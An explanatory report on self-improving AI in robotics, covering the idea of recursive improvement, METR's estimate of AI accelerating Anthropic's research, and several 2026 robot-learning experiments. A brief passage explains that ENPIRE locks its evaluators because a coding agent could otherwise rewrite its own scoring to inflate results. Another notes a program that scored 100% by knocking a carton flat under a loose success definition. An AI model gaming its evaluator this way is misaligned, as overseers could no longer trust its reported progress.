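# Self-improving AI systems that act in the physical world: what they might do, and why it is hard to foresee

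## What self-improving physical AI systems are, and which exist today

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that acts directly on the physical world through at least one actuator, which is a part that moves or alters something, such as a motor, valve or gripper. Robots, driverless vehicles, and automated laboratories and factories are all physical AI. A chatbot is not physical AI, even if a person carries out its recommendations. A self-improving system changes its own software, trained model or hardware, keeps the changes that test better, and builds on them. Machines that fit both definitions already exist, and many are robot arms in research laboratories that learn to pick up and handle objects.

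Recursive self-improvement goes further than self-improvement, because each gain also makes the system better at producing the next one. A baker who makes a loaf every Sunday, tries a little more water or a hotter oven, and keeps whatever works will bake better bread by the end of the year. This is self-improvement, but her method of experimenting stays the same. Now suppose she sees from her old notes that she learned nothing when she changed two things at once, so she starts changing one thing at a time. She then learns more from each loaf. If those lessons lead her to an even better way of experimenting, and that to another, the improvement is recursive. Better bread alone doesn't prove that the improvement is recursive, since a fixed method can keep producing better loaves for years.

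### Good's argument and "seed AI"

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes people at every intellectual task. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion" and said the machine would in effect be humanity's last invention. The Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reports in *인간 없어도 AI가 알아서 다 한다?* that people at the time took this for an intellectual game.

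Good described a feedback process in technology, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. People, AI agents, automated tests and computing infrastructure can form the loop together, so the argument does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, defined the idea more precisely in 2001 and 2007 under the name "seed AI". According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for changes that increase a system's capacity to improve, rather than only its performance at a task. The word "self" does not imply a mind, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it only to mean that a process feeds back into itself.

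Good's conclusion also requires that improvements not get harder faster than the designer gets better. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to improvement, meaning how much easier or harder each gain makes the next one. This is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a system that edits text files and one that has to pick up objects.

### What a robot consists of

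The sensors on a modern robot arm usually include cameras and gauges that read the angle of each joint, and sometimes force sensors at the gripper. The actuators are mostly motors. A trained model called the policy turns sensor readings into movements. Policies today are usually neural networks, and many are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and output robot movements, often in short bursts. Developers build these models from a large network that has already learned to relate pictures to text, then train it further on robot data.

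Much of that data comes from people who steer the arm by remote control while the system records. A policy that only copies such recordings may not produce a good action if the gripper drifts slightly off the cup, into a position that no recording covers, and the small error can then grow. In reinforcement learning, the robot instead tries actions and receives a score for the outcome. Someone or something has to score every attempt and put the cup back.

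The policy runs inside a control program, which decides which skill to use, when to look again and how to recover from a slip. An engineer or a coding agent can rewrite this program without retraining the policy. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps without a person guiding each one.

Practice on hardware is slow, so developers do much of it in a simulator, a program that computes how objects would move, collide and fall. Many simulated arms can practise at once, nothing breaks, and every trial can start from exactly the same scene. But simulators omit some of physics, such as the wear on a robot's fingertips, the glare of sunlight in its cameras, or the way weight shifts in a half-full bottle as it tips. Engineers call the difference between a system's performance in a simulator and on real hardware the simulation-to-reality gap. Some teams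 instead use a world model, a network that has learned from recordings to predict what follows an action. Its predictions can be wrong too, and a policy trained against them may learn to exploit the errors in ways that work only inside the model.

### The loop that all such systems share

Self-improving systems can have very different parts, but they run the same cycle. The system acts, measures the result, proposes a change to itself, tests the changed version, and keeps or rejects the change. It then repeats the cycle with the version it kept.

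*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review by Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), uses the running example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. Each attempt is called a rollout and ends in success, failure or a timeout. When an evaluator (a program or sensor check that judges whether the attempt succeeded) marks a rollout as a failure, a person, a fixed training rule or a coding agent proposes a remedy. The arm then tries again, over enough rollouts to distinguish a real improvement from luck. The evaluators, the acceptance tests and the memory of past attempts make up the test apparatus, which determines whether the new version is kept.

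A robot can miss the same grasp for several reasons, each calling for a repair to a different part of the system. The policy may never produce the movement that would rescue the grasp, in which case an expert's correction can teach it. The robot may mistake a light touch for a firm hold, in which case its model of contact needs correcting. Or it may have recovered from the same failure last week but not saved what worked. Less obviously, the training routine may keep choosing the wrong kind of repair, in which case the routine itself has to change. Luo and colleagues say physical recursive self-improvement begins with this last repair, because it alone changes how the robot learns rather than just what it does.

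A loop of this kind could change hardware as well as software. Roughly in order of the effort and resources required, it could revise the control program, the policy, the robot's body, or the machines and factories that make robots. Editing the control program takes little effort and is easy to undo. Retraining a policy takes more data and can erase older skills. A new gripper takes parts and labour, and a repair that worked with the old one may stop working. Changing how robots are made would take a factory.

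Self-improvement is much easier for purely digital systems. A program that edits its own code can check each version with automated tests, run many copies side by side, and restore a snapshot when an edit goes wrong. Testing each candidate version on a robot takes machine time and supervision, and wears down the hardware. Each trial also changes the conditions for the next, as objects move and calibration drifts, and restoring earlier software does not repair anything the robot broke. An automatic check for a successful grasp can also miss errors that its sensors do not detect, and training then reinforces those errors.

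### Robots, laboratories and factories

There are three kinds of physical self-improvement loop, and some are much better established than others. Researchers have observed the first in robots, where coding agents have revised training software based on experiments with real robot arms, and policies have improved by learning from their own attempts. They have observed the second in self-driving laboratories, where software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the results guide the next choice. These laboratories mainly improve their model of the material or reaction under study, which in turn improves their choice of experiments.

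The factory loop is conjecture. Automated factories exist, but people design, build and supply them. No factory has yet built another complete factory, including its robots, without human help. The prediction that physical production might grow rapidly if one did, known as the industrial explosion, is based on economic argument and extrapolation.

Even the two observed loops show self-improvement and not, so far, recursion. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) puts the dividing question compactly: does a change that the system keeps alter how it produces the next one? Luo and colleagues turn this into an experiment that somebody could run. Call the component that revises a robot's training procedure the improver. Let I₀ be the improver at the start, and I₁ the same improver once it has absorbed lessons from earlier repairs. Give both a fresh batch of failures, F. Each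 writes a training procedure in response, identical robots train under the two procedures on the same budget, and J measures how well those robots then perform. The first condition is:

J(I₁(F)) > J(I₀(F))

That is, the lessons must make the improver better at teaching robots. For the second condition the improver has to work on itself. I₁ revises itself with its lessons at hand, which gives I₂. A copy of I₁ revises itself with the lessons withheld, which gives I₂′. Recursion requires:

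J(I₂(F)) > J(I₁(F)) and J(I₂(F)) > J(I₂′(F))

The comparison with I₂′ is the most demanding part, and it is needed to rule out the possibility that any further round of tinkering would have helped just as much. Luo and colleagues found studies in which robots act better, old experience helps later learning, or a revised procedure produces better learning than its predecessor, but they found no physical study that isolates a gain from recursion. Zhou and colleagues' *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) similarly concludes that few projects update the improvement procedure at all, and fewer show that doing so yields a recursive gain. One reason is that an improver learns from a history of repairs, and on hardware each entry in that history takes at least one round of learning and physical trials.

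Software has come closer to meeting this strict standard, but not by much. In July 2026 the company Weco published an experiment in which one agent revised another, a research agent, over 100 rounds without human intervention and produced seven successively better versions. Weco also tested whether the better agent was also better at improving agents, and judged its results too weak to show that this happens reliably, according to *最先跑通具身智能RSI的，未必是模型最强的公司* (2026), a column in the Chinese technology outlet DoNews.

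### How far AI now helps to build AI

The best evidence on the less strict question of whether AI speeds up the people who build it comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates what AI models can do. METR staff examined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave them access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with its staff. METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. It called the estimate very uncertain and said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

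The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

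METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It put the share due to AI at roughly 80%, but again warned that this was uncertain. Human researchers remain in control and use the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will matter more soon. In informal polls, Anthropic's own employees gave much larger estimates of AI's effect, reckoning that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and one person's speed-up does not carry over to a whole company. For example, someone who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for training runs to finish.

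Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, conceded in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to verify. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. METR accepts no payment for its work, although Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. The estimate could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may make the models look more capable than they are, and because growth before October 2025 may have been unusually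 slow. It could also be too low if further automation of research increases the pace. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the assessment and said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

Anthropic reported in September that the share of its research and development in which people mainly set the goals and AI does most of the rest rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. DoNews cautions that this doesn't mean 26% of the work is recursive self-improvement, because people still decide which experiments to run and whether the results count.

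In Good's broad sense, this is probably the start of a recursive process, because models the company built earlier help it build the next ones sooner. It would not pass the test that Luo and colleagues propose, and nobody designed it to. It also provides little direct evidence about physical machines. Coding agents that rewrite robot software are language models of the same general kind, so faster progress at the AI companies should improve the software changes they propose, but it does not shorten the time a robot arm needs to attempt a grasp.

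### A scale of five levels, and where robots stand on it

In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere released a preprint, *The Last AI Built by Humans*, that divides the range between an assistant and a fully independent improver into five levels. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, the levels follow the transfer of decisions from people to the system. At the first level, an AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. At the second, it chooses how to upgrade. At later levels, it works out what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after deployment. At the fifth, it persistently refines the methods of improvement themselves. An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond a single task and passes to successor systems,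 so a chatbot that corrects one answer is not on the scale.

The preprint gives no timetable, but it predicts that robotics and scientific discovery will move up its levels more slowly than software engineering. According to a trade column's paraphrase in DoNews, it places the published frontier of robotics at levels 2 and 3, with level 4 appearing mostly in simulation. That fits at least one robotics team's assessment of its own work, since *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) places its robot system at the first three levels and does not claim the fifth. However, level numbers are not comparable between papers. *Who Improves the Robot?* uses levels 0 to 5 and reserves the top level for an independently verified recursive gain, while *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) grades the evidence from 0 to 3.

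Some researchers doubt that the upper levels are attainable. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science in *Could AI ever build itself?* that the idea of AI producing ever better AI on its own is "nonsense". He said that systems that refine themselves in response to feedback are decades old, and that real recursion would also require a system to improve its own training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. METR's findings do not refute him, since people still direct the work at Anthropic, but "nonsense" is a strong word given those findings. His point about hardware and testing applies most strongly to robots. Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford raised a different doubt, that if responsibility passes gradually from humans to AI, there may never be an identifiable last model that humans built.

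The research published so far gives reason for caution about both the top of the scale and the term "self-improvement" itself. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, and the Illinois Institute of Technology reviewed 1,250 papers on self-improvement and found that it works only to a limited extent, in fields such as coding and mathematics where a machine can check the answer, Kyunghyang Shinmun reported. The newspaper also reported complaints that companies now apply the term to ordinary coding automation. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen et al., 2026), a survey published at the end of September, concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further updates, but that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". The survey names three central constraints: the quality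 of the feedback, updates that interfere with one another, and the shortage of independent validation.

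## How robots rewrite their own code and retrain their own control policies

A robot's control program and policy are its easiest parts to change. During 2026 several research groups let coding agents change one or both, sometimes on real arms running unattended. Success rates rose in nearly every experiment, often from very low starting points. But people first had to build something the agent needed in each system, and some of the best-known results look stronger than they are unless the reader knows how the researchers counted an attempt.

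### Training on real arms

Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed *ENPIRE* to let coding agents handle the resetting, scoring and supervision that usually require a person to stay beside a robot during training. The team, from the chipmaker Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, published the system in June 2026. People help prepare each task, then leave the training to the agents.

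During preparation, a coding agent writes the software for safety limits, scoring and resetting, and people assess it and ask for corrections. The safety limits confine the arm to a region large enough for the task. If the arm leaves it, the attempt counts as a failure and the robot resets. For scoring, people record a few minutes of successes and failures and set targets for accuracy and speed, and the agent looks for a test that tells the successes from the failures. To judge whether a pin was in its hole, the agent combined the camera's view of the alignment with the gripper's height and an estimate of the contact force. To judge a zip tie, it checked from two camera angles that the strap had gone through the head, because a single view could make a failure look like a success.

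The reset routine finds the objects, picks them up and puts them back. In tasks with a lot of contact, it also places the arm just before the hardest step, so that the robot spends its practice time on the insertion and not the reach. Once all this software works, the researchers lock it, so the agents can call it during training but can't edit it. Otherwise, an agent could rewrite its own evaluator to raise its score without improving the robot.

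In the training stage, each agent receives a description of the task, a goal such as 100% success over 50 consecutive attempts, and starter code for training policies. It reads research papers, picks an idea, edits the training code, runs the new policy on the arm, and checks the logs and videos to see what went wrong. It may imitate recorded examples, use reinforcement learning, write control code by hand, or mix these methods. Nobody approves its commands one by one, and it has unrestricted internet access. Because the robots run unattended, the gripper's motor has limited force, so a misaligned push stalls instead of breaking something.

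On the pin task, the agents tried dozens of ideas, and a few produced most of the progress. One added 10.8 percentage points by keeping the policy close to demonstrated behaviour while it learned by trial and error. Later changes, such as a different batch size, added about a point each. The agents reached 100% sooner than a leading human-in-the-loop method.

The agents did real research, but people chose the tasks, built the robot stations and their motor control, recorded the examples of success and failure, and provided vision and motion-planning tools and a working reinforcement-learning system.

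### What the 99% counts

People often quote ENPIRE's 99% success rate on tasks that include pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, putting pins into 4-millimetre holes, and cutting a zip tie. A trial counts as a success if the robot completes the task within eight tries. This is a generous allowance, because a policy with only a 44% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in eight independent tries 99% of the time.

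The tries aren't independent, because the policy observes how the previous one failed, so this arithmetic can't give the true single-try rate. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from errors is part of what makes a robot reliable. That seems right for pins, but the ability to recover is less reassuring when the first failure cracks the part.

The T-block task, Push-T, also shows how much harder hardware is than simulation. Three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code) first wrote control code for it in a simulator. All three solved it there, with Codex and Claude Code reaching 95% in about two hours and Kimi Code taking twice as long. On a real table, two of the three failed. There, friction and the arm's response vary between trials and between robots, so a good edit can look like a bad one. In later tasks, the researchers encouraged the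 agents to combine hand-written rules with trained policies, which cope better with such variation.

### From one robot to eight

If each agent needs a robot to test its ideas, one way to go faster is to buy more robots. The ENPIRE fleet has eight identical stations, each with two arms and its own computer and coding agent. The agents share their work through Git, a version-control system programmers use to exchange and merge code. An agent that sees a good result on another station can copy the change that produced it.

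On Push-T, the time to a perfect score fell from about five hours with one robot to about two hours with eight. On the pin task, the time to a near-perfect success rate fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Eight robots were therefore between two and three times as fast as one, and on Push-T the total robot time rose from about 5 hours to 16.

The bill for the language models grew faster still. Providers charge by the token, a short chunk of text that the model reads or writes. Token use per minute grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, then rose sharply at eight. Adding agents increased the total number of tokens needed to obtain one successful policy much faster than it reduced the time. Each agent spent more time reading the others' work and less running its own robot. Eight robots is a small fleet, and a better division of labour might fix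 part of the problem, but the result suggests that robotics research may not speed up in proportion to the number of robots.

Sharing also worked from one task to the next. After the pin task, the agents wrote a summary of what they had learned. The researchers deleted the raw data and gave only this summary to agents starting a new task, seating graphics cards in a motherboard. Those agents reached a high success rate. The first condition of Luo and colleagues' test for recursion requires this kind of carry-over, but measuring how much the summary helped would require comparing these agents with equally equipped agents that didn't have it.

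### Practising in a copy of the scene

Another way to deal with slow hardware is to practise in simulation. *RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from one successful demonstration on a real robot. A coding agent rebuilds the scene in a simulator, and the system checks the simulation by replaying the recorded movements and seeing whether the objects move as they did in reality. The final state of the demonstration defines success. An agent then writes a control program, runs it in the simulation, finds the earliest step that went wrong, and revises that step.

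In simulation, first drafts of the programs succeeded on 27% of new layouts, and revised programs on 97%. On four different real robots, the finished programs succeeded in 80% of 280 trials. The 97% is for one robot only, so it isn't directly comparable with the 80%, but the simulation-to-reality gap presumably explains some of the drop. When objects in the simulated copy were 10% off in size, or the table was 2 centimetres too low, success on several tasks fell from 100% to 0%.

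Here people supplied the demonstration and a description of each robot, and a person confirmed the definition of success once per task. Confirming the definition takes little time, but it matters. In a carton-lifting task, a program that knocked the carton flat scored 100% under a loosely worded definition.

### Rewriting only the control program

In *RoboArchitect*, which Wu, Huang and colleagues at Stanford University released in October 2026, a coding agent rewrites the program around the policy without retraining the policy itself. The initial program only passes the policy's commands to the arm. The agent watches recordings of failed attempts, works out what went wrong and writes a new version, which can use object detectors and other vision models, keep notes from one attempt to the next, and take over the arm. The new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher on the practice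 episodes, and the process stops after at most five rounds.

Wu and colleagues tried this on ten pairings of a policy with a simulated benchmark. Average success rose from 9.7% to 43.3% on scenes the agent had not seen during practice, and from 12.7% to 40.2% on tasks it had not seen. On the unseen scenes, a single rewrite raised the average to 21.4%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from later rounds, in which the agent corrected its own earlier work.

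A human engineer would have thought of many of the repairs after watching enough video. One policy kept driving the arm into a juice carton until the carton fell over. The new program detects when the arm is stuck and lifts it clear. Another policy reached for the spot where a moka pot had stood in its training data and closed the gripper on a frying pan. The new program searches for the moka pot first. A third program records how far down an object the fingers were when a grasp held. Closing the gripper at 18% of a carrot's height failed to lift it, but closing at 45% worked, and the same rule then worked for an aubergine.

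The gains behind these averages vary widely. The largest came with X-VLA, a general-purpose policy that scored zero on a benchmark it had never trained for, where it commanded an open gripper at every step. The agent eventually ignored the policy and drove the arm with its own code, raising success on new scenes to 87.5%, so this gain came more from replacing the policy than from using it better. Without the two pairings that included X-VLA, the average on new scenes still rises from about 11% to about 37%.

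Gains were smaller when the policy already suited the task. Wu and colleagues also wrote a single control program for four benchmarks at once, using versions of X-VLA fine-tuned for each. Average success rose only from 45.9% to 47.0%. In one of the ten original pairings, success on new scenes fell from 27.9% to 27.8%.

People supplied the policies, the vision models, the rule for accepting a new version, and the benchmarks, which are scored and reset automatically. All the tests ran in simulation. The programs use only inputs that a real robot could have, such as camera images and the gripper's position, so they might transfer to hardware, but Wu and colleagues leave that to future work.

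ASPIRE, a system that Runyu Lu and colleagues published in mid-2026, takes this approach further by working without a trained policy. According to Wu and colleagues, its agent repairs control functions that fail, saves the repaired versions in a library, and combines them into programs that do the work of a trained policy.

### Progress that goes backwards first

RoboArchitect's scores on its practice episodes cannot fall, because the system discards any version that does worse. Without such a rule, scores can fall from one revision to the next. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an agent revised a robot's tools (the routines its control program calls to grasp, pour or fold), and the success rate was recorded after each revision. The tasks were simulated, and the evaluator stayed the same throughout.

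| | Fold cloth | Pour vase | Press by number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| After the first revision | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| After the second revision | 80% | 100% | 100% |

An observer who stopped after the first revision would have concluded that the agent was making the robot worse at pouring. The second revision drew on the failures from the first, and the success rate rose to 100%. These percentages come from few trials (five starting scenes for the cloth), so the exact values deserve little weight. But a fall to zero followed by a perfect score is a large swing, and no one could have predicted the third result from the first two alone.

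Cloth folding also improved unevenly. Over eight versions of one pick-and-place tool, the robot folded the shirt in 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 2, 2 and 4 of 5 scenes. The first four versions brought no visible gain, but some of them included fixes that later versions depended on, such as a way to pinch a thin layer of fabric.

This makes it difficult to choose a rule for accepting changes. RoboArchitect's rule would have rejected the first revision of the pouring tool. Such a rule protects the robot from getting worse, which matters a lot on hardware, but it can also block a series of revisions that has to make the robot worse before making it better. As a partial remedy, Gao and colleagues recommend rejecting the bad version but keeping the record of how it failed.

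They also revised tools on a real two-armed robot, with an operator judging the results. For a tool that tosses blocks into a bowl, the agent's first versions released the block on a timer, but the arm lagged a quarter of a second behind its commands. Later versions released the block based on the arm's measured position. The operator then filmed a person throwing, and the agent wrote an overhand throw from the video. Two versions did badly enough that the team went back to the previous one. The finished tool put all the blocks in the bowl in one trial out of three.

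Besides supervising, the operator picked the points in the camera image where the robot should grip for each fold of the shirt. On three of the five practice scenes, the operator also consulted information about the shirt's position that came from the same source as the official check. Gao and colleagues disclose this, and they retested the final tool without that information. It folded the shirt in three of the five practice scenes and in four of five new ones.

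### Improving the program and the policy together

A control program that corrects the policy's mistakes also produces recordings of how to do the task properly. *RoboEvo²* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses those recordings to retrain the policy. The improved policy fails in different places, which gives the coding agent new problems to solve and a more capable policy to use in solving them.

Each round starts with the policy attempting the tasks alone. For every failure, a coding agent (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra) looks for a solution in three ways at once: with code alone, with code and a demonstration of a similar task, and with code that hands some of the movements to the policy. If more than one works, the system keeps the smoothest. The policy then trains on the successful movements. When a failure and its correction begin from the same state, training also pushes the policy towards the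 movement that worked and away from the one that didn't. At the end of the round, the system compares the new program and the new policy with the old ones and keeps what scores better.

The main test uses LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that takes tasks a policy has practised and moves the objects or changes the goal. Over eight rounds, the policy's success rate rose from 11.0% to 84.1% on its own, and from 30.4% to 90.5% with the control program's help. The first round added 21 points to the policy's own score, the sixth added less than half a point, and the seventh added 6. The cost of running the coding agent fell from about $431 to $99 per round.

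When Liu and colleagues kept the control program fixed, the policy that learned from it reached 33.6% after three rounds, compared with 52.3% when the program improved alongside the policy. This is evidence that the two kinds of improvement help each other. The result resembles the first condition in Luo and colleagues' test but doesn't address the second, because the language model and the training recipe stayed the same throughout. The system is therefore "recursive", as the paper's title calls it, only in the looser sense of the word.

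On another simulated benchmark, RoboTwin C2R, the policy succeeded 77.5% of the time after training on 2,500 supplied demonstrations and 5,000 that the system collected itself. Ordinary training needed 27,500 demonstrations to reach 76.8%. Recordings that target a policy's current failures seem to be several times as useful as untargeted ones.

Code alone can also score well on LIBERO-PRO. In a comparison that Liu and colleagues compiled from published results, ASPIRE averages 61.4%, with high scores for handling single objects (95% and 98%) and a low score for long tasks with rearranged scenes (22.6%). EmbodiedRSI, a newer system that also works mainly by improving its code, averages 86.8%, which is higher than RoboEvo²'s policy alone and a little lower than its policy and program together. Each group tested under its own conditions, so a difference of a few points means little. The combination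 clearly adds a policy that can work without a coding agent, and such a policy costs less to run and reacts faster.

The real-robot test was more modest than the simulated one. Liu and colleagues ran the control program that had evolved in simulation, unchanged, on a two-armed robot, the Unitree G1-D. The tasks were stacking bowls, moving a block, and putting a toy into a drawer and taking it out again. The program alone succeeded 47.5% of the time. The researchers then trained a policy on 120 recordings, drawn from the program's successes and the agent's corrections of later failures. This policy succeeded 85.0% of the time alone and 95.0% with the program's help. A policy trained on 200 recordings of people steering the robot reached 80.0%.

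Each of the four tasks had ten trials, so the difference between 85% and 80% is 34 successes against 32, which could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that recordings made without human steering did about as well as a larger number made with it. The control program also stayed fixed throughout, so the robot never ran the full loop that produced the result in simulation. After each failure, a human operator put the robot and the objects back roughly where they had been before things went wrong, a job that ENPIRE automates. A simulator can do this by replaying the recorded actions. People had also supplied both the demonstrations that trained the starting policies and the basic skills from which the agent built its programs.

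### Policies that learn on the job

The systems described so far practise first and work afterwards. A robot could also learn from the work itself. The best-known attempt comes from Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company founded in 2024 by researchers from Google DeepMind, Stanford and Berkeley. In November 2025 it described a training method called Recap. The policy first learns from demonstrations. The robot then works while people correct its bad mistakes and record whether each attempt succeeded. A second network learns from these records to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. The training software uses this estimate to mark each action as better or worse than expected, then trains the policy on all the actions and their marks. Afterwards, the software prompts the policy only for better-than-expected actions.

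The company tested Recap on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. It reported that on some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate. Much of the throughput gain probably came from working faster. If each attempt took as long as before, halving the failure rate would double throughput only if two-thirds of attempts had originally failed. Speed matters commercially, but it's different from learning to do something the robot couldn't do before. The company has since tried its robots on laundry in short-term rental flats and on cardboard boxes in the back room of a San Francisco chocolate maker.

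People do more of this work than the phrase "learning from experience" suggests. Liu and colleagues group Recap with methods that depend on people intervening while the policy runs. Xiao and colleagues cite it as an example of training that is highly effective but still needs people to collect data, reset the scene and adjust the algorithm. Recap itself doesn't change as the robot learns, so the improvement isn't recursive.

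The language model that plans a robot's actions can also learn from the robot's records, although the only measured gain is small. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on general data and on records that their robot system had produced in simulation, some of which came from an earlier fine-tuned version of the same model. With the new planner, overall success on a set of kitchen tasks rose from 60.5% to 61.7%, a difference that could be due to chance even over 2,500 trials.

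### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba and a former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, doubts that any of this will lead to dexterous robots. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that human skill with objects depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, and when researchers numbed a volunteer's fingertips, the volunteer took several times as long to pick up and light a match. Most robots learn from camera images and joint positions, which don't capture touch.

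Brooks also rejects the usual reply that enough data will solve the problem, as it did for speech and images. He says those successes were possible because engineers had spent decades working out how to capture the right signals and prepare them for a learning system. Nobody has done the equivalent for touch, so by his argument more video of human hands would only add more of the wrong data.

He was criticising companies that train humanoids on videos of people or by steering them remotely. His objection applies somewhat less to a robot that practises for itself, because the robot produces the contact forces and can learn from their consequences. But the objection still holds if the robot can't feel those forces.

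ENPIRE is the best evidence against a broad version of Brooks's claim. Its arms used two-jawed grippers to put pins into 4-millimetre holes and seat graphics cards in narrow sockets. Their only substitute for touch was the torque of the gripper's motor, which Xiao and colleagues found was crucial for noticing slips and controlling grip force in precise work. So Brooks seems right that touch matters, but wrong if he means that precise manual work needs anything close to a human fingertip. The conditions favoured the robots, though, because the reset routine could start each attempt just before the difficult step and the success rate allows for retries.

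Other results fit his view a little better, but they come from very few trials. Gao and colleagues' two-armed robot unscrewed a bottle cap in all three trials and fully folded clothes in one of three. The policy on the Unitree robot did worst at putting the toy into the drawer, with a 70% success rate. Poor touch may not explain the failures in either case, since the robots also had trouble with vision, planning and reach.

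These experiments don't test the kind of dexterity Brooks has most in mind, which is moving an object about within the hand, as people do when they turn a key the right way round. One of the robots in Sun and colleagues' study has five-fingered hands, but it does tasks like picking, stacking and sweeping. Wu and colleagues list manipulation within the hand as something still to try. Brooks's prediction about human-like dexterity therefore stands, mainly because no one has seriously tested it.

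If he turns out to be right, self-improvement in software won't solve the problem. A coding agent can write better code for detecting slip from motor torque, but somebody would still have to design new fingertips with touch sensors and fit them to the robots. Policies that had learned without touch would also need new data before they could use the sensors.

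## Why improvements to parts of a robot may not improve the whole

A household task is a series of steps, and a robot can get better at several of them without ever completing the task. Better fingertips, for example, would help a robot hold things but may not help it put the shopping away. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment at the National University of Singapore in which this happened. Over 123 rounds and several weeks, coding agents worked on the software of a simulated kitchen robot. Dozens of their changes passed every test, but the robot never completed its main task.

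### 123 rounds in a simulated kitchen

The robot, an arm on a wheeled base, worked in a kitchen simulator called RoboCasa. Its main task was to take mustard and mayonnaise from the counter and put them on the top shelf of the fridge, moving anything already there to another shelf. The task takes about fifteen steps, and the condiments start outside the robot's view.

Three coding agents shared the work. One wrote the control program, which calls skills such as finding, approaching or grasping an object. A second studied recorded failures, including images from the robot's cameras, and proposed changes to the skills. If it decided that no code change would help, it could ask the third agent to find and install an outside model, such as one that plans grasps. People could repair the test apparatus, but Wang's rule barred them from writing skills, control programs or the code connecting an outside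 model to the robot.

Every change to a skill had to pass tests in the simulator. The simulator first replayed the recorded failure with the new code in place. Then the old and new versions were compared on fresh scenes and on a task the agents never saw.

This worked early on. The robot kept pointing confidently at objects that looked like the condiments, and the agent kept trying to rank those objects better. After a human repair, the evaluator reported the real problem, that no camera could see the target. The agent then asked for a model that chooses where to look next. It found that the planner it received wrongly treated the robot's starting position as an obstacle, requested a repair, and built a skill for looking around. By round 16, the robot searched for things it couldn't see. Wang writes that out-of-view failures then disappeared, but the round-by-round record lists them in many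 later rounds, including the last.

By the end, the agents had made 847 proposals, and 57 changes had passed every test. The fridge task had failed in all 486 completed rollouts. Wang had added two simpler tasks, which went little better. Moving an item from the counter to a cabinet failed all 256 times. Moving one to the sink succeeded in 14 of 230 rollouts, but in nine of those an earlier step had gone wrong. Typically, the gripper opened in the wrong place and the object happened to drop into the sink. People had made 113 repairs to the test apparatus, about twice as many as the agents' accepted changes.

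### The arithmetic of a long task

Wang's explanation starts from a formula. If a task has m steps, and pⱼ is the chance that step j succeeds once all the steps before it have succeeded, then the chance of completing the task is

S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

If a change raises pⱼ by Δpⱼ and leaves the other steps as they were, task success rises by

ΔS = (p₁ × … × pⱼ₋₁) × Δpⱼ × (pⱼ₊₁ × … × pₘ)

The first bracket is the chance of reaching step j, and the last is the chance of finishing the task after it.

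If a task has 15 steps, and the first succeeds 40% of the time and each of the others 90%, the robot completes the task in 9.2% of rollouts. If an agent then raises step 10 from 90% to 99%, that step fails only a tenth as often, which is a good result for the step alone. But only 17% of rollouts reach step 10, and only 59% of those that pass it finish the task, so the overall success rate rises by 0.172 × 0.09 × 0.590, or about 0.9 percentage points.

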